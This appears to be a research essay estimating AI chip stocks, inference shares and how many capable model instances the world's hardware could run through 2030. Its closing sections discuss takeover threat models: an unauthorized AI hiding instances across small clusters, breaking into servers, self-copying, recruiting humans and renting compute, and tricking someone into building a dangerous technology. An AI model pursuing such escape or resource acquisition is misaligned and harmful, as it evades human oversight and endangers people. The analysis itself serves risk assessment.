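The table makes the bias look more reliable than it is. All the underestimates come from a single boom, and the same surge in demand caused most of them, so they are closer to one observation than to ten. Forecasts made in 1999 for telecom traffic, or in 2022 for memory demand, would show overestimates instead.

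Forecasters may also have corrected for their past caution by now, so raising their forecasts further could easily overshoot. Epoch AI's forecast of threefold growth for 2026 was too high, and the AI Futures Project has reportedly cut its 2030 forecast even though the figures for the early years were higher than it expected.

The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. People remember *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 partly because their bold claims about computing held up, and Huber and Mills because they were so wrong. Nobody keeps a list of the many dull or vague forecasts. A fairer test fixes the questions in advance, as a survey by AI Digest did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the results, but the survey covered AI progress in general, so it doesn't show how well people forecast installed hardware.

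A forecaster who is right about hardware can also be wrong about other things. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in its scenario, and it found gains on a leading coding benchmark surprisingly slow. The scenario's forecast of computing power was more accurate.

The forecasts and outcomes also aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI supplied both the outcome data and the rate of chip improvement that Dean used. If Epoch AI has misjudged how chips compare with an H100, Dean's forecast and the outcome could be wrong in the same way.

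### What error a five-year forecast deserves

Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so no forecast in H100e is five years old, and the range for 2030 has to come from shorter forecasts. Dean's numbers imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, but actual growth is likely to be 2.6- to 2.8-fold, an error of roughly 20% a year. TSMC's two-year packaging guidance was off by about 16% a year, and Epoch AI's 2026 forecast by 18–36% in the other direction.

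How a 20% error compounds depends on whether it persists:

*same error every year: 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5*

*independent errors each year: 1.2^√5 ≈ 1.5*

The first case is more realistic, because a boom or a bust usually pushes several years in the same direction. A range of about a factor of 2.5 either way is therefore reasonable for the world total. Forecasts for a single company need a wider range, since xAI fell short by more than half within nine months.

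Applying a factor of 2.5 in either direction to the middle scenario of 350 million H100e gives a range of 140 million to about 870 million. The bottom matches the low scenario. The top is well above the high scenario's 570 million, and reaching it would require HBM output to grow faster than even the 60% a year assumed there, or chip designers to put much less memory on each chip. Suppliers have beaten their plans before, and a fab that starts construction in 2027 could still contribute by 2030. But an overshoot that large would require several inputs to expand faster than planned at the same time, whereas a fall in demand alone could produce the low figure.

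## What share of the stock is available for inference

The 2030 scenarios count every installed accelerator, but AI companies use many of theirs to train models and run experiments. The share left for inference depends heavily on what one counts. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's IPO filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving them brought in nearly all of its revenue, because customers pay for a model's output.

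Shares of chips, spending and computation also differ. Anthropic pays much more for short-term capacity than for capacity under multi-year contracts, so a dollar doesn't always buy the same number of chips. Chips also do fewer operations per second during inference, because they often wait for data from memory. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning needs twice as many chips to do the same number of operations in the same time.

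### Inference that companies book as training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, but companies book it as training or research. They do the same with the inference that generates synthetic data for training other models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) therefore distinguishes inference for outside users from inference within a developer's own training program.

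Dean's forecast for AI 2027, which divides up a leading AI company's computing power, shows how much this distinction matters. The table regroups his categories by how much they involve running models.

| Use of computing power | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Synthetic data, research assistants and monitoring | 23% | 26% | 32% |
| Post-training, mostly reinforcement learning | 16% | 24% | 19% |
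| Pre-training | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |

In 2026, serving customers takes 28%, but the first three rows, which consist wholly or partly of running models, add up to 78%.

Dean calls this allocation a best guess and not an informed forecast. The last column also depends on the AI 2027 scenario, in which the leading company delays releasing its best models and uses them to speed up its own research. Even then, the computing power serving customers grows from 75,000 H100e in 2024 to about 2 million.

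### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing

Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of OpenAI's reported $6.8 billion in cloud spending in 2024 went to research and training, leaving about a quarter for inference. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates a roughly even split, with about $8 billion of $16.3 billion going to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training money went to experiments rather than final training runs.

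These figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. In Epoch AI's high estimate, those chips would add 25% to OpenAI's fleet. They are all used for inference, so including them would raise the 2025 inference share from 50% to 60%. But OpenAI may not be able to move them to research, because Microsoft operates them.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of the computing bill spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for no more than another 7%. At least 66% therefore went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of which was also inference.

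Anthropic was rationing its services while keeping about two-thirds of its computing for other work, so a lack of customers doesn't explain the fall. A leading developer's serving share therefore depends largely on how much it chooses to invest in its next model.

### What the rest of the world's chips do

The leading developers use only a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five of them had at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

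| Developer | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The total was about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million probably running at the time. If the lower estimate of 12 million is right, the share was about half.

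The estimates for Google and Meta involve the most guesswork, because both companies divide their chips between an AI lab and other businesses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

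Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and ads that people see, are a large, long-standing use of AI chips. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. On Epoch AI's median figures, Google and Meta together used about 1.6 million H100e, or 10% of the world's running stock, for recommendations and other internal work outside their AI laboratories. Other social networks and online shops also use recommendation systems, so 10–20% is a reasonable guess for their worldwide share. Much of this work is inference, but the companies are unlikely to give it up to run more language models. Meta credits recommendations with much of the growth in its advertising business, which earns over $200 billion a year.

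The remaining chips serve smaller AI developers and companies that run open-weight models, and support work on images, audio, biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of these uses. That is the largest gap in the evidence, because these users have more chips than the five leading developers combined.

The gap may shrink as OpenAI and Anthropic take a larger part of the stock. They had 15–20% of the running total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if a 20% share grew a third faster than the world total, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. That would shift chips from older uses to language models, but also to companies that use at least half of their computing for research.

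### Forecasts of spending

S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) projects that spending on inference will pass spending on training in 2027.

| Yearly spending | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $101 billion | $532 billion |
| Training and fine-tuning | $127 billion | $336 billion |
| Collecting and preparing data | $109 billion | $295 billion |

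Inference is forecast to account for 46% of AI spending on hardware, software and cloud services in 2030, or 61% if data preparation is excluded. These are not shares of installed chips. The forecast also relies heavily on information from suppliers, who can't always know what buyers will run on chips that handle both training and inference.

The often-repeated claim that inference takes 60–80% of AI computing is no basis for an estimate without a definition and a measurement behind it. Different definitions alone could produce a range that wide, since Dean gives both 28% and 78% for the same company in the same year. Deloitte's prediction of two-thirds relies on the head of an inference-chip company.

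### Why the two budgets might be equal

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a fairly even split between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the fact that developers can improve a model's answers either by training it more or by using more computing power each time it runs, for example by having it reason for longer or try several answers. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much training lets a developer cut inference about tenfold without making the answers worse.

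Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. Raising training to 10 units lets it cut inference to 10, so the total falls from 101 to 20. Using either more or less than 10 units for training would raise the total.

The exchange rate doesn't have to be one to one. If multiplying training by 10^β lets a developer divide inference by 10^α, a small shift toward training costs β for each unit of training and saves α for each unit of inference. At the cheapest mix, the cost and the saving are equal, which gives:

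*inference share = β ÷ (α + β)*

If using ten times as much compute for training cut the compute needed for inference a hundredfold, β would be 1 and α would be 2, and inference should get a third of the total. For one budget to be ten times the other, α and β would have to differ tenfold, and Epoch AI finds no evidence of such an uneven tradeoff.

A rough check on OpenAI suggested that it used similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on around 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so one training run took as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

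The argument fails if developers run out of ways to trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Each known technique typically works over about a tenfold range, so a developer with enormous demand could use them all and still spend most of its compute on inference. Epoch AI noted earlier that running a model over its lifetime often costs far more than training it. Developers can also misjudge demand, and the argument doesn't cover failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run.

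But rapid growth lowers inference's share, because developers train models before they serve them. Suppose a company uses as much computing to train each model as to serve it a year later, and its total computing triples every year. The model it is training then needs three times as much computing as the one it is serving, so inference takes only 25% of each year's total. If its computing grew 1.5-fold a year, inference would take 40%. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, which may explain part of its low inference share. If growth slows before 2030, inference should take a larger share.

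### Moving chips from training to serving

Most accelerators can run both training and inference. A typical H100 server has eight GPUs with a total of 640 gigabytes of HBM, enough to hold Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights and about 30 contexts of 128,000 tokens. Loading the weights at 10 gigabytes per second would take less than a minute, but the operator also has to save the training run, start the serving software, test it and direct requests to the new servers. These steps probably take hours or days if the operator already serves the same model on the same type of chip. Adapting the software to a different type of chip could take much longer.

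Anthropic manages chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a single pool and assigns capacity to whatever use is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). This suggests that the company routinely moves chips between uses, although it doesn't disclose how quickly it can do so.

Networks limit some of these moves. A model too large for one server needs fast links between servers. Clusters built for large training runs usually have them, but scattered older servers may not. Distance from users matters less, because a delay of tens of milliseconds hardly affects an agent that works for minutes.

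Contracts are a bigger obstacle, since a cloud company can't take back chips that a customer has rented. Chips can still change users quickly for a high enough price. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic and agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026. Anthropic also secured $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Such deals leave less capacity for other companies.

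Some serving chips also sit idle when demand is low. If a company had enough chips for peak demand and average demand were two-thirds of the peak, a third of its serving capacity would be idle on average. Companies can reduce this waste by generating training data in quiet hours, or by limiting customers' use at busy times, as Anthropic does. Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers count the chips available to them and don't measure how busy the chips are.

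### A range for normal and maximum use

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers probably used 30–50% of their chips to serve customers. For everyone else, 40–70% is a plausible assumption, since many of them run recommendation systems or other companies' models and do little training. Weighting the two groups by their share of the running stock gives:

*low: 0.38 × 30% + 0.62 × 40% ≈ 36%*

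*high: 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 70% ≈ 62%*

Subtracting about 10 points for recommendations and other older uses leaves roughly 25–50% of the stock for serving language models and similar systems. Slower growth should raise that share, so a reasonable normal range for 2030 is 30–60%. Including reinforcement learning and synthetic data would raise that range to perhaps 50–80%.

The maximum assumes that owners stop training and research but keep their older AI systems running. The allowances below are rough assumptions.

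| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not needed for older AI uses | 80% | 90% |
| Of those, chips with suitable memory, software and contracts | 90% | 95% |
| Of those, chips not under repair or held as spares | 90% | 95% |
| Maximum share for inference | 65% | 81% |

Under the generous assumptions, a single company with no recommendation systems could make about 90% of its stock available for inference. The worldwide share could reach 65% only if nearly all owners stopped developing new models at the same time.

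The normal range has perhaps a two-in-three chance of containing the true share in 2030, because it depends heavily on users whose workloads nobody has measured. The maximum is more certain, because changing any one allowance by ten percentage points would move it by only about seven to nine points.

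## How many capable instances the stock could run at once

The number of instances that could run at once is the number of chips available for inference divided by the number each instance needs. Published estimates range from 300,000 to several hundred million. Much of the spread arises because some forecasters count one company's hardware while others count the whole world's, and because they expect instances to work at very different speeds.

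### Estimates based on one training run

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can run many copies afterwards. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ per second, that each token takes 10¹² operations, and that one copy writes 10 tokens per second:

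*3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² ÷ 10 = 300,000 copies*

Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined a human-level AI, developed around 2036, that takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run:

*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years*

The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Running them all at once would take about 32 million H100s at full 16-bit speed, more than vendors had sold by the end of 2025. The computing assumed for running each copy is also a tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which compares AI's computing needs with the brain's. Using that estimate would give 30 million copies.

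For future models, the result depends mainly on how the cost of a token grows with training. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much computing to train its next model, on a cluster 100 times as large:

| Computing needed per token | Number of copies the cluster can run |
|---|---|
| Grows 100-fold | Stays the same |
| Grows 10-fold | Grows 10-fold |
| Stays the same | Grows 100-fold |

Davidson used the middle row, which assumes that developers divide extra training compute between larger models and more data, so he expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In the top row, which is the most pessimistic, the ratio of training compute to running compute stays at GPT-3's level, and a cluster that trains a model in 100 days could run only about 10,000 copies, whatever the cluster's size.

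*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the bottom row, because GPT-4 cost less per token than GPT-3 did at its release. It assumes tens of millions of A100-equivalents in 2027, each renting for $1 an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals nearly 200 million people thinking around the clock. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of 100 million people.

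Each of these human-equivalents generates under 2 tokens per second, which is very slow by the standards of current AI services. Epoch AI puts the minimum acceptable speed at about 35 tokens per second, roughly what it measured for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 in spot checks. At that speed, Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour would support only about 8 million instances.

Other estimates include less arithmetic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the resources used to train a powerful model to run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper claim that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. For a lab with 1,000 employees, that would be 100 million workers.

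### AI 2027's 300,000 copies

Dean accounts for memory as well as arithmetic. For early 2027, he assumes the leading company runs its AI researchers on 400,000 H100e, or 6% of its computing power. He treats this as 4,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of HBM and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The AI model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes.

The company can run each copy faster by running fewer of them. If each chip holds its own set of weights and as many contexts as fit, one chip serves 440 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies, each copy gets 1,350 tokens per second. Dean settles on 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each.

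One arrangement that gives this result has four chips share a set of weights and serve 300 copies. His figure of 440 copies per chip implies 25 gigabytes per context, so each pass reads 5 terabytes of weights and 7.5 terabytes of context:

*4 × 720 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 230 tokens per second*

The 300,000 copies would then share 1,000 resident models. The estimate is sensitive to the size of each context. Without compression, the layer sizes that Dean lists would give 250 gigabytes per context, and the 4,000 chips in the same arrangement would have room for only about 236,000 copies.

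### An estimate for the whole world

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* is a rougher calculation on a personal blog, but it starts from the world's stock. It assumes 6 million H200-equivalents in early 2026, with 60% of them used for inference. A server with eight of these GPUs produces 3,000 tokens per second, and operators use half of that capacity on average. If each "digital employee" uses 100 tokens per second, a server supports 15 of them, for a world total of about 6.8 million.

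The assumed stock is well under half of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025. The same method would give about 18 million instances with the larger figure.

| Estimate | Hardware | Speed of each copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| Cold Takes | One training run's computing, spread over a year | Human speed | 300 million |
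| Aschenbrenner | Tens of millions of A100-equivalents in 2027 | 1.7 tokens per second | 100–200 million |
| Amodei | One training cluster, about 2027 | 10–100 times human speed | Millions |
| Dean | 6% of one company's computing, early 2027 | 230 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | World's GPUs used for inference, early 2026 | 100 tokens per second | 6.8 million |

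### Epoch AI's model of token supply

The best basis for a world estimate is the May 2026 model behind the earlier token totals, because Epoch AI checked it against measured performance. It covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, which make up about 40% of the world's supply by arithmetic capacity, all running Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as GPT-5 in August 2025 and 8 points below GPT-5.5, so "capable" here means close to the 2025 frontier. An AI that could do most human jobs might need much more hardware.

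For a GB200 rack whose users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the model comes down to two times, where B is the number of users:

*arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds*

*moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds*

The larger of the two determines how long the rack takes, which is why arithmetic becomes the limit above about 870 users.

In Epoch AI's model, speculative decoding triples decode speed at a given batch size. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is 1.6- to 2-fold. It also adds arithmetic, so it stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

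Before calibration, the formulas overestimated output in the 111 benchmark runs about fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. The calibration applies the arithmetic and bandwidth discounts described earlier and adds 5 milliseconds to every pass for communication and other delays. The largest benchmark systems were much smaller than a full rack, so the full-rack results are extrapolations.

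Dividing the estimated output by 35 tokens per second gives the number of instances:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all the racks | Instances | Instances per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion per second | 570 million | 11,900 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion per second | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million per second | 14 million | 300 |

Arithmetic is the limit in all three rows, because each has more users per rack than the number at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. That number falls as inputs get longer, since the work of relating tokens to each other grows with the square of the length. Storage isn't the limit, because the contexts take up at most a few terabytes per rack.

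### Agents that keep their context

The 14 million figure is too low for agents that work in long sessions, because it assumes the rack reprocesses all 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 it generates. An agent's operator would normally keep the context cache between steps and process only the new tokens. That removes most of the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

The same hardware figures give a new estimate:

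1. At 35 tokens per second, one pass can take up to 28.6 milliseconds.
2. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, a rack reads 173 terabytes per second, or about 4.9 terabytes per pass.
3. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes of that, leaving 4.4 terabytes for contexts.
4. Each context of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.48 gigabytes, so a rack can serve about 990 instances.

The 48,000 racks could therefore run about 48 million instances, more than three times as many as when they process every context from scratch. Allowing 5 milliseconds per pass for delays reduces the number to 38 million. Speculative decoding that yields two tokens per pass would raise the number to about 90 million, if the extra arithmetic didn't become the limit. About 50 million is a reasonable round figure.

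Storage becomes the limit only if agents spend most of their time waiting for programs or people. The racks have room for about 170 million contexts of this length, but only enough bandwidth for about 50 million agents to write tokens at once. They could therefore serve all 170 million agents if each wrote a little over a quarter of the time.

### From the stock to instances

The racks in these estimates contain about 8.6 million H100e. That gives the following rates:

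| Workload | Instances per H100e | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token requests | 66 | Arithmetic |
| 128,000-token contexts, processed afresh | 1.7 | Arithmetic |
| 128,000-token contexts, cache kept | 5.5 | Bandwidth |

Applying these rates to all accelerators overstates what older ones can do. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, a server with eight H100s would need about 58 milliseconds just to read Kimi K2.6's weights, so it could write only 17 tokens per second. To reach 35, its operator would need to use speculative decoding or spread the model over several servers.

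This matters less for 2030, when newer chips will make up nearly all of the stock. A Blackwell GPU has 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per H100e. Rubin should have about 3.3, based on eight HBM4 stacks and Dean's expectation that each Rubin GPU will match six H100s. Thinner memory stacks would reduce storage per chip but needn't reduce bandwidth, because the connection to the processor can stay as wide.

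The next table applies the rates to the roughly 40 million H100e likely to be operating at the end of 2026 and to the three 2030 scenarios. It assumes that 25–50% of the stock serves language models and similar systems in 2026 and 30–60% in 2030.

| | H100e serving models | Long contexts, processed afresh | Long contexts, cache kept | 8,000-token requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10–20 million | 17–33 million | 55–110 million | 0.7–1.3 billion |
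| 2030, low | 42–84 million | 70–140 million | 230–460 million | 2.8–5.5 billion |
| 2030, middle | 105–210 million | 170–350 million | 0.6–1.2 billion | 7–14 billion |
| 2030, high | 170–340 million | 280–560 million | 0.9–1.9 billion | 11–23 billion |

If owners stopped training and moved every suitable chip to inference, the middle scenario could support 1.3–1.6 billion long-context instances with their caches kept.

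These figures are far below what Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.4 times a year would give. Five years at that rate would turn 14 million instances into 6.5 billion. The entire stock in the middle scenario could run only about 580 million on the same workload, mainly because memory supply slows the growth in chips.

### Larger or more efficient models

The 2030 figures assume a model the size of Kimi K2.6, but the most capable models in 2030 could be much larger. They could also need much less hardware to run than a model of the same ability today. The table shows how a tenfold change in either direction affects the number of long-context instances with their caches kept.

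| 2030 scenario | Same model | Ten times the weights and cache | A tenth of the weights and cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 230–460 million | 23–46 million | 2.3–4.6 billion |
| Middle | 0.6–1.2 billion | 60–120 million | 6–12 billion |
| High | 0.9–1.9 billion | 90–190 million | 9–19 billion |

The figures for the larger model are upper estimates. Its weights would take up 5 terabytes, slightly more than a GB200 rack can read in the 28.6 milliseconds available for each token at 35 tokens per second, so a single rack would need speculative decoding to reach that speed. Several racks could share one set of weights, but the links between them might then slow the model down.

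Aschenbrenner roughly assumed that a tenfold increase in model size would be cancelled out by a tenfold improvement in efficiency. The efficiency of models at a given level of ability has improved very quickly. He noted that, a year after GPT-4's release, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the cost. But developers can use such gains to make models better instead of running more copies. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes they will do this until 2028, after which efficiency gains will sharply increase the number of copies. Its total for 2030 is 1.4 billion, but its tenfold increase in GPUs and 14-fold gain in efficiency would produce only about 950 million.

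When AI first gains an ability, using it can also take an unusually large amount of compute. A developer might get human-level work from a weaker model by having it reason for much longer or try a problem hundreds of times. The number of human-level workers would then be far smaller than the number of instances.

### An instance is not a worker

Token output alone is a poor measure of work because it implies an implausibly large workforce. At 35 tokens per second, an instance writes 21 times as fast as Aschenbrenner assumes a human thinks, and it can run 168 hours a week, about four times a normal working week. By this measure, 50 million instances would equal more than four billion full-time workers.

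Tokens from a model and thoughts from a person aren't equally useful. If an AI needed 100 times as many tokens as a person for the same task, an instance running around the clock would do slightly less work than one full-time employee. If it needed ten times as many, it would do the work of about nine employees. This ratio varies widely between tasks, and nobody has measured it across a whole economy.

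Some tasks also take longer no matter how fast the model writes. According to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, AI agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people to operate ordinary desktop software. An agent that has to wait for a laboratory test or a customer's reply gains little from writing faster.

Large numbers of copies may be hard to use well. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appeared within about a year, and whether that many would be useful outside certain sectors. The first objection would be weaker if AI systems could reliably manage one another.

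AI copies doing AI research would compete with their own experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI labs use about 60% of their computing for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. It argues that computing for experiments already limits research, so a lab should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people.

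Aschenbrenner accepts that computing power for experiments is the most important bottleneck. But he expects automated researchers to use it at least ten times as effectively, by avoiding bugs, testing more ideas at small scale and predicting which experiments are worth running. Even if he is too optimistic, this bottleneck mainly affects research that needs large experiments. Writing software or finding security flaws takes far less computing power beyond what is needed to run the instances themselves.

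### How much one company or AI could use

No single developer controls the world total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. If it had used every chip, it could have run roughly 10 million long-context instances with their caches kept. In the middle scenario for 2030, a company with 20% of the stock would have 70 million H100e. If it used half of them to serve models, it could run about 190 million instances of the same model, or at most 19 million of one ten times larger.

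A company whose AI could do highly paid work might quickly get more chips, because it could outbid most other users for rented ones. Cold Takes makes this point about AIs earning money to rent hardware for more copies. Existing contracts and competitors with similar models would slow the process. The chips would also come from other users, so the world total wouldn't rise until factories produced more.

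An AI running without permission would find it much harder to run that many instances unnoticed. One GB200 rack could run about 1,000 long-context instances, so a million would need about 1,000 racks, which draw 120 to 140 megawatts before cooling. The AI could instead use many small clusters, but someone would have to pay for them, or their owners would have to fail to notice that they were in use.

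### Does scarcity make AI less dangerous?

People who find hardware scarcity reassuring argue that an AI's population can't suddenly exceed what the hardware supports, and that more hardware takes years to build. The largest concentrations of chips are also in known places, where people could switch them off. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky concedes that this would be a real obstacle for hostile AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way around it, for example by recruiting human allies to rent servers.

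The protection would be strongest if only a few thousand capable instances could run. The middle scenario for 2030 would allow about 10,000 if each instance needed up to 100,000 times as much hardware as one of Kimi K2.6. That could happen if the model were 100 times larger and had to make 1,000 attempts at every step. But its developer would then have a strong reason to reduce the hardware each instance needs, and a hundredfold reduction would allow about a million instances.

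Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes, however, that a dangerous AI might not need many copies. Even if people ran very few human-level AIs, one that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit people, earn money and rent more computing. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", which fits a world with plenty of spare hardware better than one in which customers already use nearly all of it. If hardware were scarce, a growing AI would have to displace paying users, which would slow its growth but wouldn't stop the first few copies from doing harm.

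A comment on Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if models stay as inefficient as today's, an AI can't spread to every smartphone, but one AI in the only data center big enough to run it could still cause a catastrophe. For instance, it could design a dangerous technology and trick someone into building it. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* likewise finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doesn't treat it as depending on hundreds of millions of copies.

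How much the ceiling matters therefore depends on how many instances a threat needs. The ceiling does little to rule out threats that need thousands of instances, or even a million, because the stock at the end of 2026 could probably run tens of millions with long contexts. It matters more for claims about an AI population that rivals humanity's. In 2030, the stock in the low scenario could run Karnofsky's 300 million instances if the AI is the size of Kimi K2.6, but even the stock in the high scenario could not if the AI is ten times larger and no more efficient.
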